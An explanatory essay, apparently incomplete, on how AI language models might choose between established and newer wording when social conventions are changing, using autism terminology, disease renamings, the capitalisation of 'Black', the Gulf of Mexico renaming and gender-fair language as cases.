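# How AI models should handle social conventions that are changing

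## Changing conventions and the choice a model has to make

AI language models write letters, leaflets, reports and web pages for other people to read. This writing follows conventions, such as how a letter opens, what to call a group of people, and how a doctor words a finding. Most conventions are so settled that nobody notices them, but a few are changing at any given time, and during the change people disagree, sometimes angrily, about which form is right. A model has to write something before the disagreement is settled. If a clinic asks for a leaflet about autism, the model must write "people with autism" or "autistic people", or avoid both, and each choice has its critics.

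### Conventions and social norms

A convention is a regular way of speaking or acting that people keep to because they expect others to keep to it. Drivers in the United States, for example, keep right because they expect oncoming drivers to do the same. Keeping left would work just as well if everyone did it.

The philosopher David Lewis turned this idea into a definition in 1969, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out. A regularity R in how a population behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it; everyone expects everyone else to conform; everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions; everyone prefers that all conform, provided at least all but one do; and there is another regularity R′, incompatible with R, that everyone would prefer all to follow if at least all but one did. All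 this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The condition about R′ makes a convention arbitrary, since a different one could have served the same purpose.

Lewis's definition contains no "ought". In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri treats the "ought" as a separate kind of expectation. Empirical expectations are beliefs about what enough other people do. Normative expectations are beliefs about what enough other people think one should do, and may punish one for not doing. People follow a convention because they hold empirical expectations, but they follow a social norm because they hold both kinds, and would stop if either went away.

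Returning favours is an everyday norm in this sense. Someone who accepts favours and never returns one leaves other people worse off, and they hold it against that person. On Bicchieri's account, by contrast, a person who bows where everyone else shakes hands looks uncouth and is the only one who suffers for it, since one odd greeting does others no perceptible harm.

Conventions tend to become norms. Lewis argued that once a practice prevails, each person can see that the others expect and prefer conformity, so anyone who departs from it invites reproach. Bicchieri gives an example that resembles a dispute over words. Two parties need a shared signalling code, Red or Blue. Sharing Red is worth 1 to the first party and 2 to the second, sharing Blue is worth 2 and 1, and a mismatch is worth 0 to both. Suppose they settle on Red, so the first party gives up the code she prefers. If the second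 then switches to Blue, their signals no longer match and the first party has made her concession for nothing. Bicchieri lowers the first party's payoff to −1 to reflect this, and thinks it reasonable to expect the parties to introduce penalties. Whether Red is then still a convention depends on whether people keep to it to communicate or to escape the penalty.

By that standard, the autism terms are mostly a matter of norms. Readers of English understand "autistic people" and "people with autism" equally well, but a writer risks disapproval from different readers depending on the choice.

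For wording and manners, then, a social norm can simply mean a convention that people also think others ought to follow, and whose breach draws disapproval. (Bicchieri's category is wider. It takes in norms of cooperation, which in her view arise from conflicts of interest and never began as conventions.)

### When a convention is in flux

The established form of a convention is the one that was standard when the change began, and the newer form is the one competing with it. These labels refer only to order in time, not to merit. The transition is the period when people use both forms and the share or standing of each is shifting.

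A convention is visibly in flux when it meets three conditions. Competent writers or speakers currently use both forms. The balance is shifting, in how often people use each form or in which one institutions recommend. And readers take the choice as a sign of the writer's views. Without the third condition, the choice matters little. For example, "e-mail" was losing its hyphen for years, and few readers judged a writer's views by the spelling.

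The philosopher Margaret Gilbert, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines a social circle that has a convention of writing a thank-you note after a dinner party, although hardly anybody still does. She meant this as an objection to Lewis, whose definition of convention requires nearly everyone to conform. Her example also shows that one of the two kinds of expectation can fade while the other remains. Guests no longer expect one another to write, but some hosts still think they should, so a guest who sends nothing may seem normal to one host and rude to another.

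Usage is divided between "people with disabilities" and "disabled people". The American Psychological Association (APA), whose manual sets the style for much of social science, long advocated "people with disabilities". In *Person-first and identity-first language* (2015), Dunn and Andrews argued that psychologists should also adopt "disabled people", to address the concerns of disability groups.

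In clinical writing, the convention of calling everyone under care a patient is changing. *Talking about people*, part of the style guide from NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England, tells writers to try "people" instead of "patients" or "service users", except where another term makes sense, such as in clinical trials.

The autism terms meet all three conditions. "Person with autism" is person-first language, and "autistic person" is identity-first language. In *Who you are or what you have*, Kang, Baes and colleagues (2026) counted both types of phrase for 15 conditions, in English-language books from 1980 to 2019 and in online news from 2010 to 2025. Their index is the share of these phrases that are identity-first, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Averaged over the 15 conditions, the index in books fell from about 0.62 to 0.32 for plural phrases and from 0.81 to about 0.51 for singular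 phrases. The fall slowed in the later decades, and the average in the news is roughly flat.

Autism differs from that average. Its curve in the books bends back upward more strongly than any of the other 14, and its identity-first share in the news has risen. By contrast, "person with epilepsy" was the more common form throughout, and usage barely changed over the long run. Epilepsy therefore fails the second condition, and a leaflet about it poses no comparable problem.

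Research journals use the same two forms in different proportions. In *Person- and identity-first language in autism research*, Zajic and Gudknecht (2024) reviewed 12,962 abstracts from 11 autism journals and found that 65% used person-first language, 16% used identity-first and 20% used both. Identity-first language became more common in the most recent years.

Counts like these record what people write, which can differ from what they would like to write. Bicchieri describes a trap called pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group dislike a norm, but everyone keeps following it because each assumes from the others' behaviour that they support it. So a form's large share is good evidence that readers will see it often, but weaker evidence that they approve of it.

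As for the third condition, *Discursive constructions of autism on social media* opens by saying that the language used to describe autism is "never neutral". A writer's wording does give some evidence of their approach. *A comprehensive mapping review of participatory autism research over a 22-year period* sorted studies by how much say autistic people had in them. Where researchers only informed autistic people, 84% of the studies used person-first language. Where researchers and autistic people produced the work together, 80% used identity-first language, and where the autistic community controlled the work, all did. Readers also judge writers for using identity-first language. *Social media shaping autism perception and identity* warns that it may alienate autistic people who prefer person-first language or who feel policed over their words.

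"Newer" needs a qualification here, because identity-first phrases such as "autistic person" were more common in 1980. Disability activists led a campaign in the 1980s to replace them with person-first language. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual adopted person-first language in 1987, and the American Psychological Association's publication manual recommended it until the 2020 edition, according to Kang and colleagues. The backlash in favour of identity-first language came in the 2010s. "People with autism" is therefore the established form in professional writing as a result of an earlier campaign, and the recommendation to use "autistic people" is newer, although the phrase itself is older.

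### How a model comes by its conventions

A model's habits of wording have four sources, and they act at different times.

The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a large corpus. It picks up conventions without being explicitly taught them, roughly in the proportions and settings in which they appear in the corpus. A request that resembles a journal abstract should therefore tend to produce the wording of journal abstracts, and one that resembles a post by an autistic writer should tend to produce the wording of such posts. Grammar may also matter, because Kang and colleagues found identity-first phrases more common in the singular than in the plural, by about 0.17 on their index in books and 0.24 in news. A model that had absorbed this pattern would be more likely to use person-first wording in a leaflet about "people with autism" in general than in an account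 of one person.

In post-training, the next stage, developers train the model further toward the behaviour they want, using example answers, ratings of its output and written principles. If the raters or the principles favour one form, the model shifts toward it, even if nobody at the company considered that particular term. Pretraining and post-training together produce the model's default, which is what it does without instructions.

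The other two sources, the system prompt and the conversation, change only the text the trained model works from. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company deploying a model places before the conversation. A hospital group might put its house style there. The conversation can contain the user's signals, meaning evidence about which form the user or the intended reader expects, such as the wording of the request, a document the user pastes in, or a correction to the first draft. Either source can override the default for the task at hand. If neither indicates which form to use, the model uses its default, and the developer has in effect chosen for a clinic it knows nothing about.

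### Quotation, and whose words they are

A model can choose whether to write "autistic people" in its own prose, but when it quotes a title, a statute or somebody's speech, it must keep the original wording, even while the convention is changing. *Preferences for Identity-First and Person-First Language* (Schuck, Chetcuti and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of what autistic adults like to be called, and its subtitle includes both forms, ending "Autistic Adults/Adults With Autism". A reference list has to copy that subtitle exactly. A clinic's feedback report must also quote a patient's remark as it was said, whatever form the rest of the report uses.

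Software can react to a word without accounting for how it is used. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) cites a 2023 finding that programs for detecting toxic language labelled any text related to disability as toxic. The finding concerns classifiers and is little evidence of how well current models write, but a model that "corrected" every quotation containing a disfavoured term would make a similar mistake.

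It also matters whom the words describe. Users who call themselves "a person with autism" are choosing their own description, and a model helping with their cover letter should not replace it. *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis* notes that person-first language is so widespread that many individuals find others correcting how they talk about themselves. When the user writes about a third person, such as a brother or a pupil, that person's preference counts most, and the user may be able to report it. *Ableism in Applied Behavior Analysis*, a guide for practitioners, uses identity-first language, but its authors would switch to person-first language for any autistic person who prefers it.

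*Re-Consenting Pediatric Research Participants as Legal Adulthood Approaches* notes that one can adopt an individual's preferred terms when dealing with that individual, but that authors writing about autism in general have to decide for themselves. The paper uses identity-first language, with "on the autism spectrum" as a supplement.

### The clinic leaflet

Suppose a clinic employee asks a model for a one-page leaflet about "our autism service for adults". The request uses neither "autistic adults" nor "adults with autism", and the system prompt doesn't specify terminology. Autistic adults, their relatives and other clinicians will all read the leaflet in the clinic's waiting room. The model will have to refer to the people the service is for within a sentence or two.

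"People with autism" has long been the professional norm, and *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis* still describes such person-first language as standard in most training and professional circles. Many autistic adults prefer "autistic people", though Schuck and colleagues found no consensus. Official guidance also varies. NHS England's guidance for health staff, *Meeting the needs of autistic adults in mental health services*, uses "autistic people". Western Michigan University's summary of the current APA rules, *APA 7 Bias Free Language Guidelines* (2025), permits either form, or a mixture, unless the writer knows that a group clearly prefers one. The writer still has to judge how clear a preference has to be.

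There are four main answers to what the model should write:

- It should write "people with autism", following the established convention until the newer one has plainly replaced it.
- It should write "autistic people", following the newer convention because many of the people whom the leaflet describes prefer it.
- It should follow the user's signals, looking for evidence of what this clinic and its readers expect and asking if there is none.
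- It should choose wording that avoids the contest as far as possible, such as "adults on the autism spectrum", and tell the user that usage is divided.

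## The case for following the established convention

If the model follows the established convention, the clinic's leaflet will say "people with autism", which most readers will see as ordinary courtesy. The case for following the convention starts with how strangers show each other respect.

### Respect that strangers can read

The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun argued in 2000 that being civil means displaying respect, tolerance or considerateness, and that a person can have these attitudes without displaying them. *Civility* (Love, 2017), a thesis critical of Calhoun's account, repeats the example of a man who respects his neighbour's wishes by carefully walking around the lawn, but is still uncivil because he sarcastically promises not to step on the "precious grass".

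A display of respect works only if the other person can recognize it. Calhoun therefore argues that it must use signs that the wider society already counts as respectful, which she calls a "common language". Someone who wants to be civil has to find out how to communicate an attitude, which is different from working out how people ought to be treated. A display can fail despite good intentions, because actions have social meanings regardless of what the person meant by them.

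A model may write text, such as a clinic leaflet, for readers who can't ask it what a phrase means. People in the clinic's waiting room will read past familiar wording to the opening hours, but unfamiliar wording will make some of them stop and wonder what the clinic is trying to tell them, and a few may not understand it.

The number of people who read a model's output is another reason to follow the established convention. A columnist who adopts a new term early does so in her own name, and her readers can judge her for it, but a model adopts it for thousands of clinics, schools and councils at once, most of which never discussed it. The company that trained the model has no mandate to make the change on the public's behalf if the public hasn't agreed on it.

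Love's main objection is that a society's rules of respect can be wrong. Civility then conflicts with genuine respect, and Calhoun accepts that people must weigh one against the other. Love imagines a woman called Mina, whose country expects every guest to bless the dictator on entering a house. The dictator's purge killed her family, so when she is invited to dinner, she bows to her hosts and thanks them instead. On Calhoun's account she has failed to display respect, although she acted out of love for her neighbours. Love would let her explain herself and agree on another gesture with her hosts. That works better in a conversation than in a leaflet, which has no room to explain its wording.

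Calhoun's argument also depends on people having a shared language of respect. Love points out that in a plural society, one group's signs of respect may not be part of another group's language, and this also happens when a convention is changing. For example, a patient's mother may read "people with autism" as considerate while the patient reads it as a slight. The argument then favours whichever form more of the actual readers will recognise as respectful, which is usually, but not necessarily, the established one.

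### Reforms the public did not take up

Many proposed changes never spread far beyond the people who proposed them. The Liberal Patriot's *What Americans Think About the "Language Wars"* summarises a national survey by *The New York Times* and the polling company Morning Consult that asked people whether they would use various contested terms. Most would say "pregnant women" rather than "pregnant people" or "birthing people", and "breastfeeding" rather than "chestfeeding". They were more likely to say "Asian" or "Asian American" than "AAPI" (Asian American and Pacific Islander). Most preferred "Hispanic" and "Latino" to "Latinx", which only 2 to 4% of Hispanic Americans use, according to several other polls. However, most seemed to agree with dropping "spaz", an insult derived from the name of a medical condition.

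The survey measured what people would say, which is weak evidence of what they would mind reading. Someone who would never say "pregnant people" may not mind reading it in a leaflet. National samples also contain few members of any small group, so most respondents can be comfortable with a term that most of the people it describes dislike. The survey is better evidence that the newer terms are unfamiliar than that they offend people.

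The Liberal Patriot also cites a larger survey in which 80% of Americans agreed that "political correctness is a problem in our country". People can agree with that statement for different reasons, and it isn't about any particular word. A 40-year-old American Indian man in one of the study's focus groups was mostly worried about saying the wrong thing, because he no longer knew whether to say "Jew" or "Jewish", "black" or "African-American". His difficulty supports the case for stable wording, but it doesn't indicate hostility toward those groups.

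The article quotes the linguist John McWhorter, who thinks these terms fail because they come from "above or outside a community". In his view, educated activists suggest them, and the people they describe never start using them. If he is right, a model that adopts such a term early may leave a clinic with printed leaflets in wording that nobody uses two years later.

However, failed reforms are easier to notice than successful ones, because people soon stop seeing a successful reform as a reform. McWhorter's own usage is an example. In a 2021 article that Language Log's *Curated language* (2021) quotes at length, he mocks a Brandeis University list of "oppressive" language that advised against "victim", "trigger warning" and "walk-in". In the same article he approves of "chairperson", which he learned to say about thirty years earlier, and of "enslaved person" in place of "slave". Some of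 his readers could not see why "enslaved person" was an improvement when "person who was incarcerated" was not.

### The euphemism treadmill

Another argument is that even a successful change of name achieves little, because the new term inherits the stigma of the old one. The psychologist Steven Pinker called this the "euphemism treadmill" in a 1994 newspaper essay, since reposted as *The Euphemism Treadmill* (Pinker, 2024). People invent a polite word for something distasteful, the word picks up the distaste, and they need another. "Water closet" gave way to "toilet", then "bathroom", then "rest room". In Pinker's view, giving a concept a new name does not change how people feel about it. Wiktionary's *euphemism treadmill* credits Sharon Henderson Taylor with describing a "euphemism cycle" in 1974, twenty years before Pinker's essay.

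McWhorter applies the idea to disability. "Crippled" became "handicapped", then "disabled", and some people now say "differently abled". He predicts that if "person living with a mental health condition" replaces "mentally ill", people will shorten it within a generation to "mental-health-condition people", which will carry all the old associations. On this view, a model that adopts the newest term makes its readers learn a new word for a benefit that soon wears off.

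The evidence for the treadmill consists mostly of such sequences. They are real, but they leave out every word that kept its standing, so they can't show how often stigma catches up or how long that takes. Some histories also don't fit the treadmill well. In the *Times* survey, "black" and "African American" were both still acceptable after decades in use. And the campaigns for "autistic people" and "disabled people" revived older phrases, though the treadmill would lead us to expect new ones.

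People who accept the euphemism treadmill also disagree about what follows from it. In a passage reproduced in Language Hat's *McWhorter on the Euphemism Treadmill*, McWhorter calls the process inevitable and "healthy", because opinions change more slowly than words. In another, quoted in Drum (2016), *Here's Why We Keep Making New Names for Marginalized Groups*, he describes each new term as an attempt to refashion thought and as the only remedy available, though a temporary one. The trans writer Julia Serano had independently arrived at much the same idea, which she called the "activist language merry-go-round". Serano (2014) agrees with Pinker about the mechanism and expects terms for trans people to keep changing until the stigma ends. A new term is still worth having if it stays free of stigma for twenty years.

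Old words can also become unusable. According to Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for How Our Language Evolves*, Native Americans and European Americans alike preferred "redskin" in the 1800s, but it was a slur by the 20th century. One Language Log reader wrote that politeness means following current usage, so a person who still says "Negro" is being rude, whatever the reason for the change. Another replied that McWhorter was defending people who already follow the current consensus against critics who want them to adopt a future one. Both can be right, because the euphemism treadmill is a reason to wait until usage has settled but not to keep using the old word after that.

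### What counts as established

A rule to follow the established form "until the newer one has plainly replaced it" needs a test for replacement. The simplest test is frequency: a form stays established while most writers use it. This test is slow to detect a change, though, because it counts text written under earlier guidance. Another test is whether the authorities writers consult still recommend the form. These authorities can change their advice suddenly, sometimes before many people use the newer form.

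The two tests give different results for autism, since most journal abstracts still use person-first wording but official guidance no longer favours it. A workable compromise is to treat a form as established in a field as long as most writers there use it and no body whose guidance they follow has withdrawn it. By that standard, "people with autism" is still established in the journals, but its standing in England's health service is doubtful.

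### Changes that come with a date and a scope

The test is much easier to apply when a recognised body announces a change. On 28 November 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended "mpox" as the new name for monkeypox. *WHO recommends new name for monkeypox disease* (2022), from PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, gives the reasons. People had reported racist and stigmatising language to the WHO during that year's outbreak, and the old name dated from 1970, long before the WHO's 2015 advice on naming diseases. The old name was also misleading, because scientists now believe that people catch the virus from rodents and other small forest mammals, as Michigan Public's *In 2022, the name 'monkeypox' was nixed* (2025) explains.

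The WHO planned for both "monkeypox" and "mpox" to be used for one year, because experts feared that changing the name in the middle of an outbreak would cause confusion. After that, "mpox" would be the preferred term, but "monkeypox" would stay searchable in the international classification of diseases so that people could still find older records. The recommendation covered only the name of the disease, since a separate committee names viruses. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adopted "mpox" the same day, in a letter to colleagues (CDC (2022)).

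A model could follow the instructions for renaming monkeypox with almost no judgement of its own. It could write "mpox (monkeypox)" during the year when both names were accepted, and "mpox" alone after that. It would leave the titles of older papers and the name of the virus unchanged. Because the date of the switch was published, a writer can look it up instead of guessing at public opinion.

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose Stylebook many American newsrooms follow, made a similar change on 19 June 2020, when it began capitalizing "Black". On 1 June it was still telling readers that it used lowercase, in a post that Brookings' *A public letter to the Associated Press* (2020) quotes in urging it to switch. *The decision to capitalize Black* (Daniszewski, 2020) describes more than two years of research and discussion, and limits the capital to the racial, ethnic or cultural sense,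 leaving the color lowercase. According to PBS's *Capitalizing B in Black*, *The Seattle Times* and *The Boston Globe* had already changed in late 2019, and PBS changed on 9 June 2020. A model following the most widely used stylebook would have switched on 19 June, several months after the first big papers and well before most of the public had a view.

The AP's authority covers only the people who choose to follow it. The Liberal Patriot's article on the language wars, written years later, still has "black" in lowercase. Authorities also disagree about "white". The AP decided in July 2020 to keep it lowercase. Daniszewski argues in *Why we will lowercase white* that white people generally don't share one history and culture, and that white supremacists capitalise the word. The National Association of Black Journalists capitalises both words, according to The DePaulia's *The capital B in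 Black matters*. The model has to choose between two respectable rules unless the user names a style guide, which settles the question.

A new name sometimes comes with a new definition. In June 2023 liver associations from the United States, Europe and Latin America renamed "nonalcoholic fatty liver disease" as "metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease", partly because many specialists and patients found "fatty" and "alcoholic" stigmatising. The new diagnosis requires at least one metabolic risk factor, such as high blood pressure or raised blood sugar, while the old one relied mainly on ruling out heavy drinking and other causes. A model summarising a 2015 trial should keep the trial's term, because the patients met the old definition. In a patient leaflet it should probably give both names, since patients diagnosed years ago may not recognise the new one.

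In software, following the wrong convention can cause an error. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, used to call the main line of a new project "master". Since October 2020 it has called it "main", while existing projects kept whatever name they had. A command that refers to "master" in a project whose branch is called "main" will usually fail. A model can therefore default to "main" in a new project, but it has to check which name an older project uses.

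### When authorities disagree

An official name change with a clear date and scope settles less when another authority rejects it. On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order renaming the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America". According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *The Associated Press v. Budowich* (2025), the AP said it would keep "Gulf of Mexico" and acknowledge the new name, explaining that its readers around the world need to recognise the place. The same order changed the name of the Alaskan mountain Denali back to Mount McKinley, and the AP accepted that change because the mountain lies entirely within the United States. The AP was in effect judging how far the president's authority over names extends, which is clearer for a mountain in Alaska than for a sea that Mexico and Cuba also border.

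On 11 February the White House began to exclude AP reporters from the Oval Office and other restricted spaces. The AP sued, and in April a district judge ordered the White House to restore its access. On 6 June the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended part of that order. Free Speech Center's *Appeals court hands AP incremental loss* reports that the two judges in the majority thought the president could consider journalists' viewpoints when deciding whom to admit to such spaces. The full court let the suspension stand in July, and the appeal was still pending in October 2025, when dozens of news organisations filed a brief supporting the AP. These rulings concern only access, so US agencies and the AP can each go on using their own name for the gulf.

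In February 2025, Google Maps began showing "Gulf of America" to users in the United States, "Gulf of Mexico" to users in Mexico, and both names to everyone else. A chatbot can do the same only when it knows where the reader is. Under the established-convention view, "Gulf of Mexico" is the better default for a shipping report that will circulate in Houston and Veracruz, because readers in both cities know that name. The chatbot should still use "Gulf of America" for an American federal agency that asks for it.

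US agencies have also been going back to "monkeypox", against the WHO's recommendation, Michigan Public reported in September 2025. A page by the US health department, HHS, describes the WHO's emergency declaration of August 2024 as concerning "the monkeypox outbreak". A CDC report of August 2026, *Monkeypox Virus Surveillance* (Sandford and colleagues, 2026), is weaker evidence of the reversal, because its title refers to the virus, whose name the WHO's recommendation did not cover. But HealthDay, a medical news service, used "mpox" when it covered the same study in *CDC Characterizes Changing Epidemiology of Mpox Infection* (2026).

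Following the established form now means writing "monkeypox" in a US federal document and "mpox" in one for the WHO. Calling one name old and the other new is also confusing, since "monkeypox" is both the older name and the more recent American policy. For a general reader, "mpox" is still the better choice because the WHO, the international body responsible for naming the disease, chose it and has kept it. A model can add "also called monkeypox" for Americans who see the other name on a government website.

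### Whose convention, and who objects to it

Less official conventions vary in the same way, but nobody announces the differences. A British commenter on the Language Log article wrote that in some forty years of committee work, every woman he had known in the chair was happy with "Madam Chairman". Another reader, with as many years on committees, had never heard the phrase. An American who teaches at a community college thought it would provoke laughter there. These are anecdotes, but each man was describing what he took to be normal, and a model that treated one of their conventions as the established one would sound odd to the others.

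A reader's age also affects how a term comes across. A Liberal Patriot writer recalls an older neighbour in a small Missouri town who referred to a "colored person". The writer could not tell whether the man meant it as a put-down or was trying to say "person of color". A term can remain normal for one generation after a younger one has started hearing it as an insult, and a waiting-room leaflet has readers from both.

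A harder problem for the position is that people can reject the established form used to describe them. The argument from civility assumes that readers find familiar wording respectful, and these readers don't. If writers wait until the newer form has clearly replaced the old one, these people have to put up with the old one until everyone else changes. Waiting also relies on other writers to change first, since no form would ever be replaced if everyone waited. A model that writes for thousands of clinics might hold back the change by waiting, though a single clinic would not.

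Defenders of the established form can answer that a group's members often disagree among themselves, and that the loudest objections may come from a minority. That is a fair reply about "Latinx", but it is less convincing about the leaflet, because the clinic wants to reach autistic adults, many of whom prefer "autistic people".

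## The case for following the newer convention

Supporters of the newer convention would have the leaflet say "autistic people", because many of the people it describes have asked for that wording. The phrase slows readers who find it unfamiliar by a second or two, whereas "people with autism" describes some autistic readers in words they have already rejected.

### The claim to name oneself

If a woman called Katherine asks her colleagues not to call her Kathy, they should stop, and she doesn't have to prove that "Katherine" is the better name. The name is hers, and using it takes them almost no effort. Supporters of the newer convention extend this courtesy from individuals to groups, because a group's members live for years with the words others use for them, and everyone else only has to learn a phrase.

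Autistic advocates have also given reasons for preferring "autistic person." Jim Sinclair, quoted in *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis*, described autism as "a way of being" that is inseparable from the person. On that view, "person with autism" is inaccurate because it suggests that someone could stop being autistic and remain the same person. Lydia X. Z. Brown, quoted in Bosman and Thijs's *Language Preferences in the Dutch Autism Community* (2023), argues that anyone who needs the word order as a reminder that autistic people are people never really believed it.

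Katherine can decide what everyone calls her, but no autistic person can decide for all the others, so applying the argument to a group requires evidence of what the group wants. *Exploring an e-learning community's response to the language and terminology use* traces person-first wording, too, to self-advocacy, in this case the 1970s movement of people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. The argument from self-naming therefore supports "autistic people" only to the extent that autistic people prefer it today, regardless of whether the term is newer.

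### Value lock

Another argument is specific to models, which learn from text that people have already written and so may keep repeating old wording unless someone corrects them. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru et al., 2021) calls this risk "value-lock". Social movements deliberately change language to challenge the prevailing account of a subject. A corpus collected at one moment contains little of the new language, and that little can get lost among the rest. If nobody updates the model, the products built on it keep older and less inclusive ways of thinking in circulation.

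The people pressing for a change may also be under-represented in the corpus. Bender and colleagues cite the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a large collection of web text. Its makers discarded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. This removed pornography, but it also reduced the amount of text from online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people. Such filtering can also discard pages where people reclaim a slur.

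Bender and colleagues argue that social movements change the text models learn from. As evidence, they cite Wikipedia, where editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly as Black Lives Matter grew, and went back to write up earlier incidents. They add that a movement the media ignore will have little effect on that text.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warns that value lock could make it harder for people to reclaim terms or devise more inclusive ones, particularly if people adopt a model's wording and that wording ends up in later training data. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) uses remote work as an example of a changed convention, since many employers considered it unprofessional before the pandemic. A model trained mainly on older text could still advise an employee to apologise for working from home.

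All of this describes a risk. None of these three papers measures how far a model's wording lags on a particular term, although *Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024) tested models on gendered language and found them conservatively biased and inconsistent. The direction of the lag also varies. English-language books from 1980 used identity-first phrases more than later books did, so a model that leaned towards old books would not necessarily write "people with autism". Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain often enough to keep up, but they thought further training on well-chosen text might help.

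Value lock weakens the argument that a company should keep the established form because it has no mandate to change the public's language. Bender and colleagues argue that building a definition of a shifting topic into software is a political act even if the developers keep things as they were. Leaving a model's default alone is therefore also a choice. Defenders of the established form can reply that the default at least began as the public's own usage.

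### Steering

In *Adhering, Steering, and Queering*, Strengers, Qu and colleagues (2020) go further and propose that developers could use text generators to work against existing gender norms. They invent a newspaper headline, "Men need to do more to help around the home", and object that "help" implies that housework is the woman's responsibility. "Adhering" to current practice would remove gender from the headline and say that everyone needs to do their bit. "Steering" would push against the norm by saying that men need to do their equal share. "Queering" would unsettle the usual categories, for instance by asking whether children should do all the housework. Strengers and colleagues prefer steering here, because the neutral headline hides that men do less housework than women.

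The scenarios are fictional, and Strengers and colleagues did not test them on readers. They also accept that a norm that needs steering in one place may need the opposite elsewhere, and that generated text may be a poor way to pursue equality. They look for openness about the assumptions behind a text, among other qualities, and point out that a developer could instead steer secretly, for example by making every chatbot male without explaining why.

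Following the newer convention is a much smaller step than steering, in which a model words text to advance a social goal. A model that writes "autistic people" is adopting wording that a group already uses for itself. A clinic could be happy with that wording in a leaflet and still object if the leaflet promoted a cause the clinic never mentioned.

### What gender-fair wording changes

Research on gender-fair language provides the most evidence for the claim that older terms do harm. Gender-fair language avoids using masculine forms for everyone. English speakers mostly do this with neutral words, such as "police officer" for "policeman", while German speakers often name both sexes, as in "Lehrerinnen und Lehrer" (female and male teachers).

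Sczesny, Formanowicz and Moser (2016), in *Can Gender-Fair Language Reduce Gender Stereotyping and Discrimination?*, reviewed studies in several languages and concluded that masculine forms consistently make people think of men more than women. They didn't combine the results into an average effect, but a later experiment gives a good idea of the effect's size. Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries*, repeated a 2001 study of 90 people with 1,479 participants recruited by 12 laboratories. Participants named three celebrities in each of four categories, such as politicians and singers, and the researchers counted how many were women.

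People who read the masculine plural named about 2.5 women out of a possible 12. Those who read a word pair named 3.6, and those who read a form with a capital I in the middle, such as "PolitikerInnen", named 5.5. The masculine and the two inclusive forms differed by 0.84 standard deviations, which is large for a change of a few letters. But the capital-I form looks almost identical to the feminine plural, so some participants may have thought the question was about women. The word pair avoids that problem, and its effect was still 0.51 standard deviations.

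Wording that leads people to name more women may not lead them to treat women better. Some experiments come closer to measuring treatment by asking people for judgements. In an Austrian study that Sczesny and colleagues describe, participants judged men better suited than women to a chief executive's job when the advertisement used the masculine title, but equally suited when it used both the masculine and feminine forms. The wording made no such difference for a project leader. Women were also more interested in jobs when the titles did not end in "-man". These results are ratings and stated interest, so showing an effect on hiring would take records of who applied and who got the job. Sczesny and colleagues also note that the evidence comes mainly from experiments, and they call for more research on everyday language.

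Writers' behaviour is easier to change than their attitudes. Generic "he" had disappeared from the American Psychological Association's journals by 1985, after the association issued guidelines that authors had to follow. Austria fines companies whose job advertisements address only one sex, and 9% of its advertisements use masculine generics, compared with 27% in German-speaking Switzerland. But training sessions led English speakers to use gender-fair pronouns only slightly more often and didn't change their attitudes, so a model that adopts a newer form may spread its use but do little to change attitudes.

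A newer form can also harm the people it is meant to help, particularly early in a transition. Italians found a woman less persuasive when researchers introduced her as "professoressa" rather than the masculine "professore". In Poland, conservative participants gave lower ratings to female applicants who used a feminine job title. *Language, Cognition, and Gender* describes a German-language study in which people estimated lower salaries for jobs done mostly by women when the job titles appeared in both masculine and feminine forms. A model that put the newest feminine title on a Polish woman's CV without asking her might therefore lose her an interview.

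The objection that gender-fair language is hard to read is weaker. Sczesny and colleagues cite experiments in which gender-fair texts were as readable as those using masculine forms. *What affects people's use of and attitudes toward gender-inclusive language?*, a more recent review, also reports that these forms generally don't hinder reading, but cites studies that found poorer comprehension in specific conditions.

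### Names and pronouns

Research on misgendering (referring to someone as the wrong gender) concerns real harm to identifiable people, but most of it shows only correlations. *Chosen Name Use Is Linked to Reduced Depressive Symptoms* (Russell, Pollitt and colleagues, 2018) counted the contexts, up to four, in which 129 transgender young people could use their chosen name. Those who could use it in more contexts had less depression and less suicidal thinking and behaviour, after adjustment for personal characteristics and social support. Gender Inclusive Biology's *Using chosen names reduces odds of depression and suicide in transgender youths* reports that one more context was associated with 29% fewer suicidal thoughts. The word "reduces" in that title is too strong, because a family that uses a child's chosen name is likely to be kinder in other ways too, and no adjustment will capture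 all of them.

Assigned Media's *Journal Club* describes a study in which 39 transgender people kept diaries for ten days, and 72% of them recorded being misgendered. People who recorded more slights of any kind also reported more depression and anxiety, and lower self-esteem. The slights may well cause low mood, though people can also notice slights more when they already feel low.

A larger study, *Is Social Gender Transition Associated with Mental Health Status* (Morandini, Kelly and colleagues, 2023), used the records of 357 children and adolescents with gender dysphoria at a London clinic, 60% of whom had changed their names at least partly. It found no association between changing names and mood disorders, anxiety disorders or suicide attempts. The records showed whether patients had changed their names, but not how many people around them used the new ones.

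A model should use a named person's own name and pronouns even if the benefit is uncertain, because doing so takes almost no effort. These studies provide much less evidence about which phrase to use for a whole group in a leaflet.

### Words for addiction

In addiction medicine, official bodies have already replaced much of the older vocabulary. Eschliman, Kokaze and colleagues (2025), in *Stigmatizing Substance Use Terminology in Grant Abstracts Following High-Level Language Guidance*, date the change in American psychiatry's diagnostic manual to 2013, when it adopted "substance use disorders", and describe further US guidance in 2017 and 2021. Zwick, Appleseth and Arndt (2020), in *Stigma*, argue that the language of addiction care is dated and can promote stigma. (Two of them edit a journal with "Substance Abuse" in its title.)

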